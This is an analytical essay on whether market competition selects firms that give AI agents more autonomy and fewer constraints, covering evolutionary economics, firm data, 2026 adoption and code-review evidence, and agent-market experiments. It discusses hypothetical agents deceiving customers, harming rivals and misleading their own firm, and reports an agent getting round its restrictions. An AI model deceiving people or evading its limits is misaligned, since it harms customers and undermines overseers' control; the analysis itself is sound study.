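### Penrose, Winter and the need for habits

Edith Penrose's *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) criticised Alchian's use of biology. Animals compete because they produce more offspring than can survive. Firms have no offspring, so Alchian needed another explanation for why there are enough of them to compete. The obvious one is that people start firms to make profits, but his theory was supposed to work without motives. Penrose also objected that firms try to change their environment as well as adapt to it. Ashby, for example, could advertise its human approver or campaign for a law requiring one.

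Levallois (2011), in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, concludes that Penrose also had political reasons for distrusting these analogies. She suspected them of a conservative bias, as in social Darwinism, and had defended the scholar Owen Lattimore against McCarthyism. But her point about motives does not depend on her politics. It also applies to AI, because any explanation of why new, highly automated firms would enter a market must include people who expect to make money from them.

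Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions selection needs to produce the results Friedman predicted. One requirement is that firms keep doing what they did when they succeeded. Friedman had allowed for firms that act at random. If such a firm makes a good choice by chance this year and grows, it is no more likely than any other to make a good choice next year, so its growth just gives more resources to an average firm.

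Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, proposed that firms inherit *routines* from their past. Routines are settled ways of doing things, such as how a shop sets prices or whom a buyer consults before placing an order. Staff teach them to newcomers, so a routine can outlast everybody who started it. In their theory, the most profitable firms tend to drive out the others, which is selection between firms, but firms also change from within by searching for better routines.

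Ashby's approval rule and Barlow's habit of letting the AI act alone are both routines. An AI agent is also a routine, in an unusually literal sense. When a chain opens a new branch, it has to teach its habits to new staff, who may misunderstand or ignore them, but it can install the same agent there in an afternoon.

### When the wrong firms survive

Nelson and Winter realised that the most profitable routine might depend on market conditions, which change as firms grow. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Blume and Easley modelled this with firms that can pay for production only out of their own past earnings. If one firm always earns a clearly higher return than another, and their owners are equally patient, the less profitable firm's share of the capital shrinks towards zero, as Friedman argued. But as the more profitable firms expand, they change prices, and the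 new prices can change which firms do well. The economy may then cycle without ever settling into the efficient state that Friedman's argument was meant to justify. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a survey of this research, Blume and Easley add that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

A firm that loses money can also survive if investors keep lending to it. Blume and Easley show that selection among firms then becomes selection among investors. Their 2006 paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found that investors with mistaken beliefs eventually lose all their wealth to those with accurate beliefs, provided that all investors are equally patient and markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event.

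Suppose that letting AI act without approval leads to a costly scandal in one year out of ten on average. One investor, Carr, puts the chance at 10 per cent, and another, Dunn, puts it at 2 per cent. They save the same share of their wealth and bet every year on whether there will be a scandal, dividing their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the chances they assign. In a quiet year Dunn's wealth rises by about 9 per cent relative to Carr's. In a scandal year Carr's rises fivefold relative to Dunn's. Carr wins in the long run, but takes about 27 years on average to build a tenfold lead. There is also a 35 per cent chance that the first ten years will all be quiet, in which case Dunn's wealth would more than double relative to Carr's despite the less accurate estimate.

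This result can fail when markets are incomplete, and in practice people can hardly bet on AI scandals directly. Optimists may push up the price of a risky asset so far that accurate investors sensibly spend more now and save less. Their share of wealth then shrinks, although neither their beliefs nor their decisions were mistaken. A market could therefore go on funding firms that underrate the dangers of automation, or equally, cautious firms that overrate them.

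Maximising profit can also be bad for survival. The 2007 survey reports a result by Dutta and Radner (1999) on firms with random earnings whose owners want the largest expected stream of dividends. Such owners never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses will always bankrupt it. A firm that kept larger reserves would pay its owners less but last longer. An approver could work like a reserve for Ashby if the main benefit is preventing rare disasters, since the rule would cost money in most years but save the business in a few.

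### What selection between firms requires

Taken together, these criticisms suggest that selection between firms works well only under certain conditions:

- *Entry*: somebody must try the better practice. A market can't select a way of working that no firm uses, and it selects slowly if new firms find it hard to get in.
- *Hard budgets*: firms that lose money must eventually run out of it. A firm has a soft budget if a government, a parent company or a hopeful investor keeps covering its losses.
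- *Lasting differences*: a firm that does better this year must tend to do better next year, and for the same reason. If rivals copy the practice quickly, or if the advantage was luck, growth doesn't favour the practice for long.
- *Time*: the process must run for long enough to matter before conditions change.

Weak firms may survive even where many firms fail. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a theory in which large organisations have protection that small ones lack, so only small firms need to be strong competitors to survive. It also reports simulations in which weaker strategies persisted because they had become established early. If approval-free trading became standard before firms discovered its drawbacks, it could be similarly hard to replace with a better practice.

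### The speed of selection

Suppose that an industry has two types of firm, and that the sales of one type grow faster than the sales of the other by s a year. Let p be the faster type's share of total sales. Then

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p).

The formula follows from the two types' growth rates. If the slower type's sales grow at rate g and the faster type's at g + s, total sales grow at g + s × p. The faster type's share therefore grows at (g + s) − (g + s × p) = s × (1 − p), and multiplying this by the share p gives the share's rate of change, s × p × (1 − p). The common rate g cancels, so the result is the same whether the industry is growing or shrinking.

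The share p changes slowly when it is close to 0 or 1, and fastest when the two types have equal shares. The natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) rises by s every year. Going from 5 to 95 per cent raises it by about 5.9, which takes about 5.9/s years.

| s | Time from 5% to 95% | Yearly gain in share at 5% | Yearly gain in share at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 294 years | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
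| 0.2 | about 29 years | 1 point | 5 points |
| 1 | about 6 years | 5 points | 25 points |

(The gains are the rates at that moment, so over a full year the change would differ a little.)

If firms pay for growth out of profits, s depends on how much extra profit the better practice earns per pound of sales, how much of that profit the firm reinvests, and how much capital it needs per pound of sales. Suppose that dropping approval earns Barlow an extra 2p per pound, that Barlow reinvests half of it, and that it needs 50p of capital for each pound of yearly sales. Then s is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Most retailers would welcome an extra 2p of profit per pound, but at that rate the practice would take about three centuries to transform the trade.

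Luck also affects which shop ends up larger. Suppose the two shops start equal, and each shop's growth also varies at random from year to year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If s is 0.02, there is a 41 per cent chance that Ashby is the larger shop after ten years. If s is 0.2, the chance is about 1 per cent. When s is small, the shop with the worse practice will often be larger by chance, so managers who copy a successful firm may well copy the wrong one.

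### Growing past a rival or copying it

The average firm can come to rely more on AI because firms that already rely on it grow faster than others, or because individual firms leave more decisions to AI. The Price formula, which Hendrycks applies to AI agents, separates these two effects. For firms, z is the share of decisions a firm leaves to AI, and w is its sales at the end of the year divided by its sales at the start. Cov(w, z) then measures selection between firms, and E(w × Δz) measures change within firms.

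In a hypothetical market with two firms of equal size, one leaves 20 per cent of its decisions to AI and doesn't grow, while the other leaves 60 per cent and grows by 10 per cent in a year. The average, weighted by sales, starts at 40 per cent. If neither firm changes its habits, selection raises the average to about 41 per cent by the end of the year, because the second firm is now slightly larger. If each firm also hands another 10 per cent of its decisions to AI during the year, the average rises to about 51 per cent, and the change within firms is about ten times as large as the effect of selection. For selection to match it, the second firm would have to triple in size in a single year.

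This bears on the claim that autonomy spreads by selection and not by intention. In the example with two firms, ten of the eleven points come from decisions made by people in those firms. If most real change is like this, autonomous AI spreads mainly because many managers choose to adopt it, and they could be persuaded or required not to.

A defender of the argument could answer that managers say yes because they are afraid of what will happen if they don't. That is often true, but how much danger they face depends on s. Suppose again that the shops start with equal sales. If s is 0.2, Ashby has 12 per cent of their combined sales after ten years. If s is 0.02, it still has 45 per cent, so its manager has some room to act on principle and would be exaggerating to say that competition leaves no choice.

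Selection can act on practices as well as on firms, as it does in Critch's and Dafoe's arguments. Alchian called imitation the economic counterpart of genetic heredity. On this view, change within firms is also a form of selection. It is much faster than selection between firms, because a firm can copy a practice in months but may take decades to outgrow a rival.

Imitation depends on what managers believe, though. Alchian observed that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which may not be what made them successful. He added that copying lets managers avoid decisions that would be inexcusable if they turned out wrong. A practice can therefore spread without being profitable, and it can stop spreading once managers learn that it isn't. Better information can't stop selection between firms in the same way, because it doesn't remove Barlow's advantage.

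### What the evidence shows about firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which we would not expect if markets quickly eliminated the inefficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011), a review of research on differences between producers, reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one. Some of the gap must come from measurement error, but economists find such gaps in so many industries and countries that error is unlikely to explain them fully.

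Less efficient firms can survive partly because customers don't always buy from the most efficient producer. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied US plants that made nearly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete, sugar and block ice. They had data on physical quantities as well as revenue, so they could separate a plant's efficiency from its prices. They found that survival depended on profitability, not efficiency alone. Efficient plants tended to charge less, and differences in demand between plants affected survival more than differences in efficiency did. For example, an inefficient concrete plant can do well if it is the closest one to a building site.

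This favours Ashby if its customers like having a person in charge. But it gives no general protection against harmful AI, since an agent that exaggerates also raises demand.

Selection also needs profitable firms to grow, and this step seems weak too. *Corporate Performances and Market Selection* (Bottazzi et al., 2010) followed manufacturing firms in France and Italy. The more productive firms tended to be more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability explained much about which firms grew. In terms of the formula, s was small even though firms differed a great deal. Profitable firms may not grow because their owners take the profits out of the business, are content with its size, or can't find more customers.

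Roughly 8 per cent of US firms shut down in a typical year, according to the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, and about half of new US business premises survive for five years. But most of the firms that close are small and young, so they account for a much smaller share of sales than of firms. A high closure rate also does not show by itself that markets are selecting the more efficient firms, because an industry would be no more efficient if firms closed at random.

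There is at least one large exception, in retailing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) studied American retailers in the 1990s and found that nearly all of the growth in labour productivity came from new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. Many of the new stores belonged to large national chains, and many of those that closed were single independent shops. The productivity gap was large and lasted for years, and a chain could repeat the same routines in town after town. These conditions are about as favourable to selection between firms as any could be, and Barlow might have them too if it could open new branches run by the same agent.

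The studies mostly cover manufacturing and retailing before modern AI, so they don't show how large s is for firms that drop human approval. But they suggest that Friedman's version of the argument is too strong as a general rule, because firms slightly less efficient than their rivals often survive for a very long time.

### AI adoption in 2026

Surveys show that AI use is already spreading faster than selection between firms could easily explain. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau survey question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*, both discussed the bureau's figures in August 2026.

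The Census figure counts firms, so it could not rise because firms that use AI grew larger. It could change only if firms opened, closed, or started or stopped using AI. At the usual rate, about 5 per cent of firms would have closed in eight months. If the same number of new firms replaced them and were twice as likely to use AI, that would add about 1 percentage point to the figure. The other 3 points of the rise would have to come from existing firms that took up AI. The assumption about new firms is a guess, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to it.

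The change is faster among large companies. McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 40 per cent of firms with yearly revenue above a billion dollars were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Firms of that size rarely go bankrupt, and new ones don't appear in such numbers within a year, so nearly all of the increase must come from change within existing firms.

In the same survey, the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that profit is driving adoption yet. Firms could be investing now for profits they expect later, as they often do with new technology, or they could be copying each other, for the reasons Alchian gave. In both cases managers are acting on what they expect or observe, before the market has done much to reward or punish anyone.

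Neither survey measures autonomy, so the figures show how fast firms are taking up AI and not how fast they are dropping approval.

### Could AI make selection much faster?

The best argument that automated firms could replace others quickly starts with what normally limits a firm's growth. Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm can only expand as fast as its experienced managers can train new ones to work with them. A firm run largely by AI agents would avoid much of this limit, because it could copy an experienced agent whenever it needed another. It would also need less capital than a firm that has to fit out offices. Suppose that automation adds 5p of profit to each pound of sales, that the firm reinvests all of it, and that it needs only 5p of capital per pound of sales. Then s, the automated firms' yearly growth advantage, is 1, and they go from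 5 to 95 per cent of the industry in about six years.

Customers might also become quicker to switch. At present people stay with a supplier out of habit, because it is nearby, or because comparing alternatives is tedious. An AI agent buying for a customer could compare every supplier each time and move the order to save a few pence. This would weaken the differences in demand that keep inefficient producers in business in Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's data. New firms could also enter more easily if a few people with AI agents could start a business that once needed fifty employees.

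Competition between AI agents could be faster still. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran artificial markets in which 20 agents earned money by answering arithmetic questions, and replaced the agents that went bankrupt with altered copies of profitable ones. On average, 0.74 agents (about 4 per cent) failed per round under one payment rule and 1.99 (about 10 per cent) under another. Those rates are not far from the yearly closure rate of US firms, but a round lasts only as long as it takes to answer a question, so a market like this could go through the equivalent of a century of closures in an afternoon.

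Real firms can't go through rounds like that, because they have leases, staff and contracts, and customers take time to learn what a firm is like. But a firm can replace its agents without going bankrupt. A company could test hundreds of agents every day and keep the ones that earn most, so selection among its agents would be fast even if the company grew no faster than before.

The main difficulty for this case is that the same features help rivals catch up. If Barlow can install an experienced agent in an afternoon, Ashby can often buy the same one from the same supplier. The gain in market share depends on s multiplied by the number of years the advantage lasts, so even a very large advantage has little effect if competitors remove it quickly. With s at 1, a lead of eighteen months takes the automated firms from 5 per cent of the industry to about 19 per cent, not 95. With s at 0.2, a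 lead of five years takes them to about 12 or 13 per cent.

Ashby would catch up by dropping human approval, so people would no longer make its decisions. If AI makes copying easier, it may therefore spread autonomy faster while making selection between firms less important. The exception would be a developer that used its own most capable agents to run businesses and sold weaker ones to everybody else. Its advantage could be large and lasting, and the slow rates of replacement in the older evidence would then be a poor guide.

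The case also depends on the industry. A firm that sells software, advertising or remote customer service can add capacity by copying agents, but a builder or a care home can't. A shop like Barlow still needs warehouses and vans, so an advantage in making decisions is worth less to it. In some industries the law already requires a person to sign. An s of 1 is therefore possible for some purely digital businesses, but only if dropping approval adds several pence to every pound and nothing goes wrong that costs more.

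## Does giving AI systems fewer limits and less oversight pay?

An automated firm will outgrow its rivals only if automation still raises its profit after it has paid for everything that goes wrong. Hendrycks's argument separately assumes that giving AI more autonomy raises a firm's profit (the *autonomy premise*) and that weakening the AI's side-constraints does too (the *constraint premise*). Researchers have measured AI's effect on output in some detail, but seldom its effect on profit. Hardly anyone has measured what real firms earn by letting AI cheat, so the constraint premise has to be judged mostly by reasoning and by the history of other industries.

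### What a human approver adds

Hendrycks expects firms to drop human approval gradually. People check the AI's work carefully at first, months or years go by without a correction, and the firm then removes the checks to save money. Whether this makes business sense depends on how much the checks were improving the decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, which is close to how Ashby works. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

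The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Adding AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, while adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55 per cent right, the AI got 73, and people advised by the AI got 69. When the task was to identify birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI got 73, and together they got 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

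These systems are much older than today's agents, and most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed list of answers. But if the pattern is general, the autonomy premise will become true one task at a time, as AI overtakes people at each. Ashby's approver, who once improved the shop's prices, would then make them worse, and Ashby would also be paying the approver's salary.

The experiments measured typical performance, but an approver may be most valuable for stopping rare disasters. Suppose Ashby's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the approver costs £150 a day and catches 60 per cent of mistakes. If 0.5 per cent of decisions are mistakes that cost £50 each, the approver saves £150 a day and just breaks even. If the agent improves and the mistake rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the approver saves only £30 a day. But suppose one decision in 100,000 is also a blunder that costs £200,000.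 An approver who caught 60 per cent of these would save another £1,200 a day on average, far more than the £150 cost.

But such a blunder happens only about once every 100 days, and someone who has just approved tens of thousands of sound decisions in a row is unlikely to be reading closely. If the approver would catch only one blunder in twenty, the total savings would be £130 a day, less than the approver's pay. Ashby would then be right to drop the approver on grounds of cost, although the danger of a blunder would be as great as ever.

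### Evidence from software

Software firms offer the best test of the autonomy premise, because their developers already use agents heavily and keep records of everything they change. In the industry's version of Ashby's approval rule, a colleague normally reviews each batch of changes a developer proposes, called a *pull request*, before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers took up AI in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same.

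The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 per cent, with wide margins of error, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The announcement made little difference. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising for months.

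The company could not review all this new work as it had before, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Together, these changes imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews also became thinner. Reviewers commented on about 21 per cent of pull requests by the end, down from about 39 per cent. The company had asked for more code and had not asked for less oversight, but it coped with the extra code mostly by giving the reviewing to AI. Late in the period it also began approving some changes automatically.

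This seems to be how Hendrycks's story would look from inside a firm, and the company did not obviously suffer for it. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before. But more pull requests do not necessarily mean more profit, and the share of changes undone does not measure security holes, breakdowns, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also unusually well placed to gain, since it set no limit on what developers could spend on AI and had many new projects. In its older code, the estimated gain in output from AI was about 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

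Other firms seem to be responding to the extra volume in the same way. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said they had turned to AI review because they had more pull requests than they could handle. Between 39 and 46 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, and between 13 and 23 per cent let AI write them on its own.

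Much of the extra code never reaches a user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They then measured how much the two groups' output differed at each stage of the work:

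| Tools the developer used | Increase in saved code changes | Increase in software releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines | about 40% | about 10% |
| Also agents that work alongside the developer | about 140% | about 30% |
| Also agents that work unsupervised | about 180% | about 30% |

The last two figures for releases are the same because the unsupervised agents could not release software themselves. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to the work people still do in between, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This measures how easily one input can replace another, with zero meaning not at all.

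A bottleneck of this kind gives firms more reason to remove people as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a new feature takes a team ten hours, six to write and four to review. Dropping review would let the team ship about 1.7 times as many features. If AI cuts the writing to 36 minutes, the team needs 4.6 hours per feature with review and 0.6 without, so dropping review would let it ship nearly eight times as many. Review still takes four hours, but it now accounts for most of the time spent on each feature. I think this is the strongest argument for the autonomy premise.

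The extra features also have to be useful to someone. Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The share that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have time for them. A team that shipped eight times as many features might likewise find that its customers wanted only a few of them.

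Gains across the whole industry look smaller still. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6 per cent. That is far less than the advantage an automated firm would need to take over an industry within a few years, though newer tools have larger effects.

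Some firms have also reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts in August 2025, weeks after introducing an AI system to answer calls, and admitted that it still needed the staff. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and both were in customer service, where callers notice a bad answer at once and complain.

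### Oversight without approving every decision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will escape human control, still accept part of the autonomy premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that requiring a person to approve every action usually destroys most of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. The silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied fit the first outcome fairly well.

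Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms have options between approving every decision and leaving the AI alone. A firm can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something looks wrong. Ashby could let its agent set most prices freely, cap how far a price may move in a day, and have the agent ask a person about only the ten largest orders. Autonomy, measured as the share of decisions made without approval, would rise from zero to 99 per cent, and the shop might still be safer than when a bored person approved everything.

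They expect firms to adopt such controls mainly out of self-interest, because uncontrolled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. This is plausible for errors that cost the firm money. But a cap on prices doesn't stop an agent from falsely telling 500 customers a day that the last item is about to sell out. Each message is too minor to trigger a check, and each brings in a little extra money.

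### Who bears the harm, and who can see it

Whether a firm profits from putting weaker limits on its AI depends on who is harmed when the AI breaks a rule and whether anyone notices. The table shows the usual consequence for the firm in each case.

| Who bears the harm | Somebody notices | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that uses the AI | The firm corrects or replaces the AI | The firm keeps losing money and may keep the AI |
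| The firm's customers | Customers leave or pay less | Customers stay |
| Outsiders (external harm) | Customers have little reason to leave, so any penalty comes mostly from courts, regulators or public anger | No penalty |

If Barlow's agent orders 10,000 umbrellas in a drought, Barlow will fix the agent. If it sends people the wrong goods, customers will shop at Ashby instead. Barlow loses money in both cases, so it has a reason to prevent these harms even without a law. But if the agent sells repaired phones as new, and the phones work well enough, customers don't learn that they have lost anything. If it floods a rival's website with false orders, Barlow's customers may even benefit from lower prices. Volkswagen's emissions software was a hidden harm until investigators found it. The drivers had cars that performed well, and most of the people who breathed the fumes weren't Volkswagen's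 customers.

Hendrycks's example of a weakened side-constraint, "don't get caught", amounts to an instruction to do harm only where nobody notices. The constraint premise is therefore most plausible for hidden harm and harm to outsiders, and least plausible for harm that customers can see. These boundaries are not sharp, because some customers care about outsiders and will boycott a firm that pollutes a river.

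A manager who wants to exploit the hidden cases also needs an agent that cheats only customers and rivals. A salesman who lies to customers may also pad his expenses, and an agent that deceives customers might likewise mislead Barlow about its own results. If dishonesty spreads in this way, some of the harm from loosening the constraint falls on the firm. This objection fails if developers learn to confine the dishonesty to customers and rivals.

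History gives the constraint premise some support. Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. They say these races happened because firms could leave others to bear the harm from poor safety. Passengers could not inspect a steamboat's boiler, and workers could not easily judge the fire risk in a factory. The races ended, they argue, when regulation made firms bear the costs themselves. This is reassuring about what law can do, but steamboat boilers had been exploding for decades before an American law of 1852 brought in serious inspections.

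### When accidents cancel the advantage

Suppose Ashby grows by 5 per cent a year, and Barlow, with a less constrained AI, grows by 10. Each year there is also a 10 per cent chance that Barlow's AI causes an accident that halves the size of the firm. Barlow's average yearly growth is then

1.10 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) − 1 = 0.045,

or 4.5 per cent, which is already a little below Ashby's. Over a long period Barlow does worse than this, because growth compounds and a firm that has halved has to double to recover. Its typical long-run growth is

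exp(ln 1.10 + 0.1 × ln 0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 per cent a year. The five-point advantage has become a disadvantage of more than two points.

The answer changes if other people bear part of the loss:

| Share of the loss that Barlow bears | Barlow's size after an accident | Typical yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 50% of its former size | 2.6% |
| Three quarters | 62.5% | 4.9% |
| Half | 75% | 6.9% |
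| None | 100% | 10% |

Barlow keeps an advantage until it has to bear about three quarters of the damage. A court that made it pay for half would reduce the reward for carelessness without removing it. A firm also can't lose more than it owns, so others bear any damage beyond that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a version of this point, writing that it is little comfort that a careless company will eventually go out of business if it is powerful enough to bring down civilisation first.

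Even where Barlow bears the whole loss from an accident, its rivals may wrongly conclude that its approach is better. There is a 59 per cent chance that Barlow has no accident in its first five years, in which case it would by then be about 26 per cent larger than Ashby if they started at the same size. Managers who copied the more successful shop would copy Barlow. Accident losses also favour careful firms only if accidents hit careless firms and spare careful ones. If every shop used the same agent and it failed in all of them at once, they would all shrink together and none would gain from having been more careful.

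### The case that safety sells

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the market rewarding caution is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded slowly, published safety information voluntarily, and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence, and was about to shut down when they wrote in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Tesla had also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to say how much this would hurt the company. They believe safety helped cause these differences in success.

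Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in money and technology as well as in caution. The example also reflects regulation as much as market pressure, because a regulator took away Cruise's licence. Car crashes are also an unusually visible harm, with an identifiable victim and company. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrast. Researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms harm users, so companies have suffered little for neglecting the question, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely on such algorithms more heavily.

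They also argue that a badly behaved AI would not get far enough to do serious damage. If somebody asks a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its owner will switch it off and redesign it. Firms give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. This is a good reply to fears about an AI that takes instructions too literally, but the careful cheats that worry Hendrycks would pass every one of these trials. Developers do act on misbehaviour they can see. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a planned model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, and OpenAI had paused some training earlier that month after an agent got round its restrictions.

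Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on safety and investigate every accident thoroughly because a bad reputation can ruin them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that competing operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not erode safety where customers want it and where regulation, technical standards and liability are strong.

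Much depends on those conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation as a race to the bottom, so the same industry seems to have gone from one pattern to the other as rules and expectations developed. Nuclear power is a weaker test of competition, since many reactors have belonged to state companies or regulated monopolies. Its safety also came with limits on its growth. Boudry and Friederich report that some analysts think excessive regulation has held the industry back, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a public backlash severely limited it. Coal and gas, whose harm is harder to see, kept most of the market despite their pollution. Deaths from a reactor accident are easy to attribute, but nobody can say which power station caused a particular case of lung disease.

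The safety of aeroplanes and reactors also doesn't include honesty. An airline satisfies its passengers by supplying an aircraft that stays in the air. A customer wants a sales agent that works, but Barlow wants one that sells, and an agent can be reliable at misleading people. These industries are better evidence that firms will buy AI that rarely breaks down than that they will buy AI that refuses to cheat for them.

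### Where the comparison with older technologies fails

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors for two reasons. First, AI has a wider range of uses. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, such as losing its coolant, and regulators can require protection against each. A general-purpose AI might help somebody make a biological weapon, concentrate political power, or seize computing power for itself, and it probably poses some dangers that nobody has identified yet. Second, developers understand deep-learning systems far less well than engineers understand reactors.

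They don't think AI's breadth or opacity would make it selfish. An AI with many uses will be tested in many ways, so different people will select it for different good qualities. And farmers bred animals successfully even though animals are opaque too. But neither reply addresses selection for profit, in which firms keep AI that earns money by harming people who can't tell. Breadth makes such harm harder to trace, because each regulator sees only its own industry. Opacity makes it harder to prove, because investigators can't simply read an AI system to find out whether it would cheat.

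Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about detection. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that people checking an AI can examine its internal workings and use other AI systems to help. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they recommend separate rules for each industry and early collection of evidence. They admit that regulators might be too late if firms adopted AI very quickly, but said in 2025 that they had not yet seen rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. AI use has since spread quickly in software development. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing more of the code than people were within months of the announcement, and the usual quality measures showed nothing unusual.

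## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments?

Researchers can't rerun the software industry with honest agents to see whether dishonest ones earned more, but they can make similar comparisons in small markets they design. These experiments can show that selection among AI agents is possible and which traits a particular market rewards, but not, on their own, that the markets in which firms operate reward the same traits. That depends partly on how closely the rules the designers chose resemble those that real buyers and sellers face.

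### A market for arithmetic

The arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues built has variation, retention and differential fitness by design. Every agent ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before it sees any question. Each run began with 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds, and a round went as follows:

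1. Every agent received the same sum, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and submitted an answer.
2. Each agent earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong, and paid whatever charges its market imposed.
3. An agent whose balance had fallen below zero went bankrupt and left. Balances started at 1,000.
4. For each bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". A new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

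In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to make money. In the other, wrong answers were free but each *token* of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit, so an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens per answer to make money. The first agents were far from both targets.

Nobody told the agents how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody gave the payment rules to the model that rewrote the prompts either. No agent could have deliberately planned to make a profit, so any adaptation had to come from which prompts the program copied.

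Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied survivors at random. These are the averages over ten runs of each version:

| Market | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
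| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
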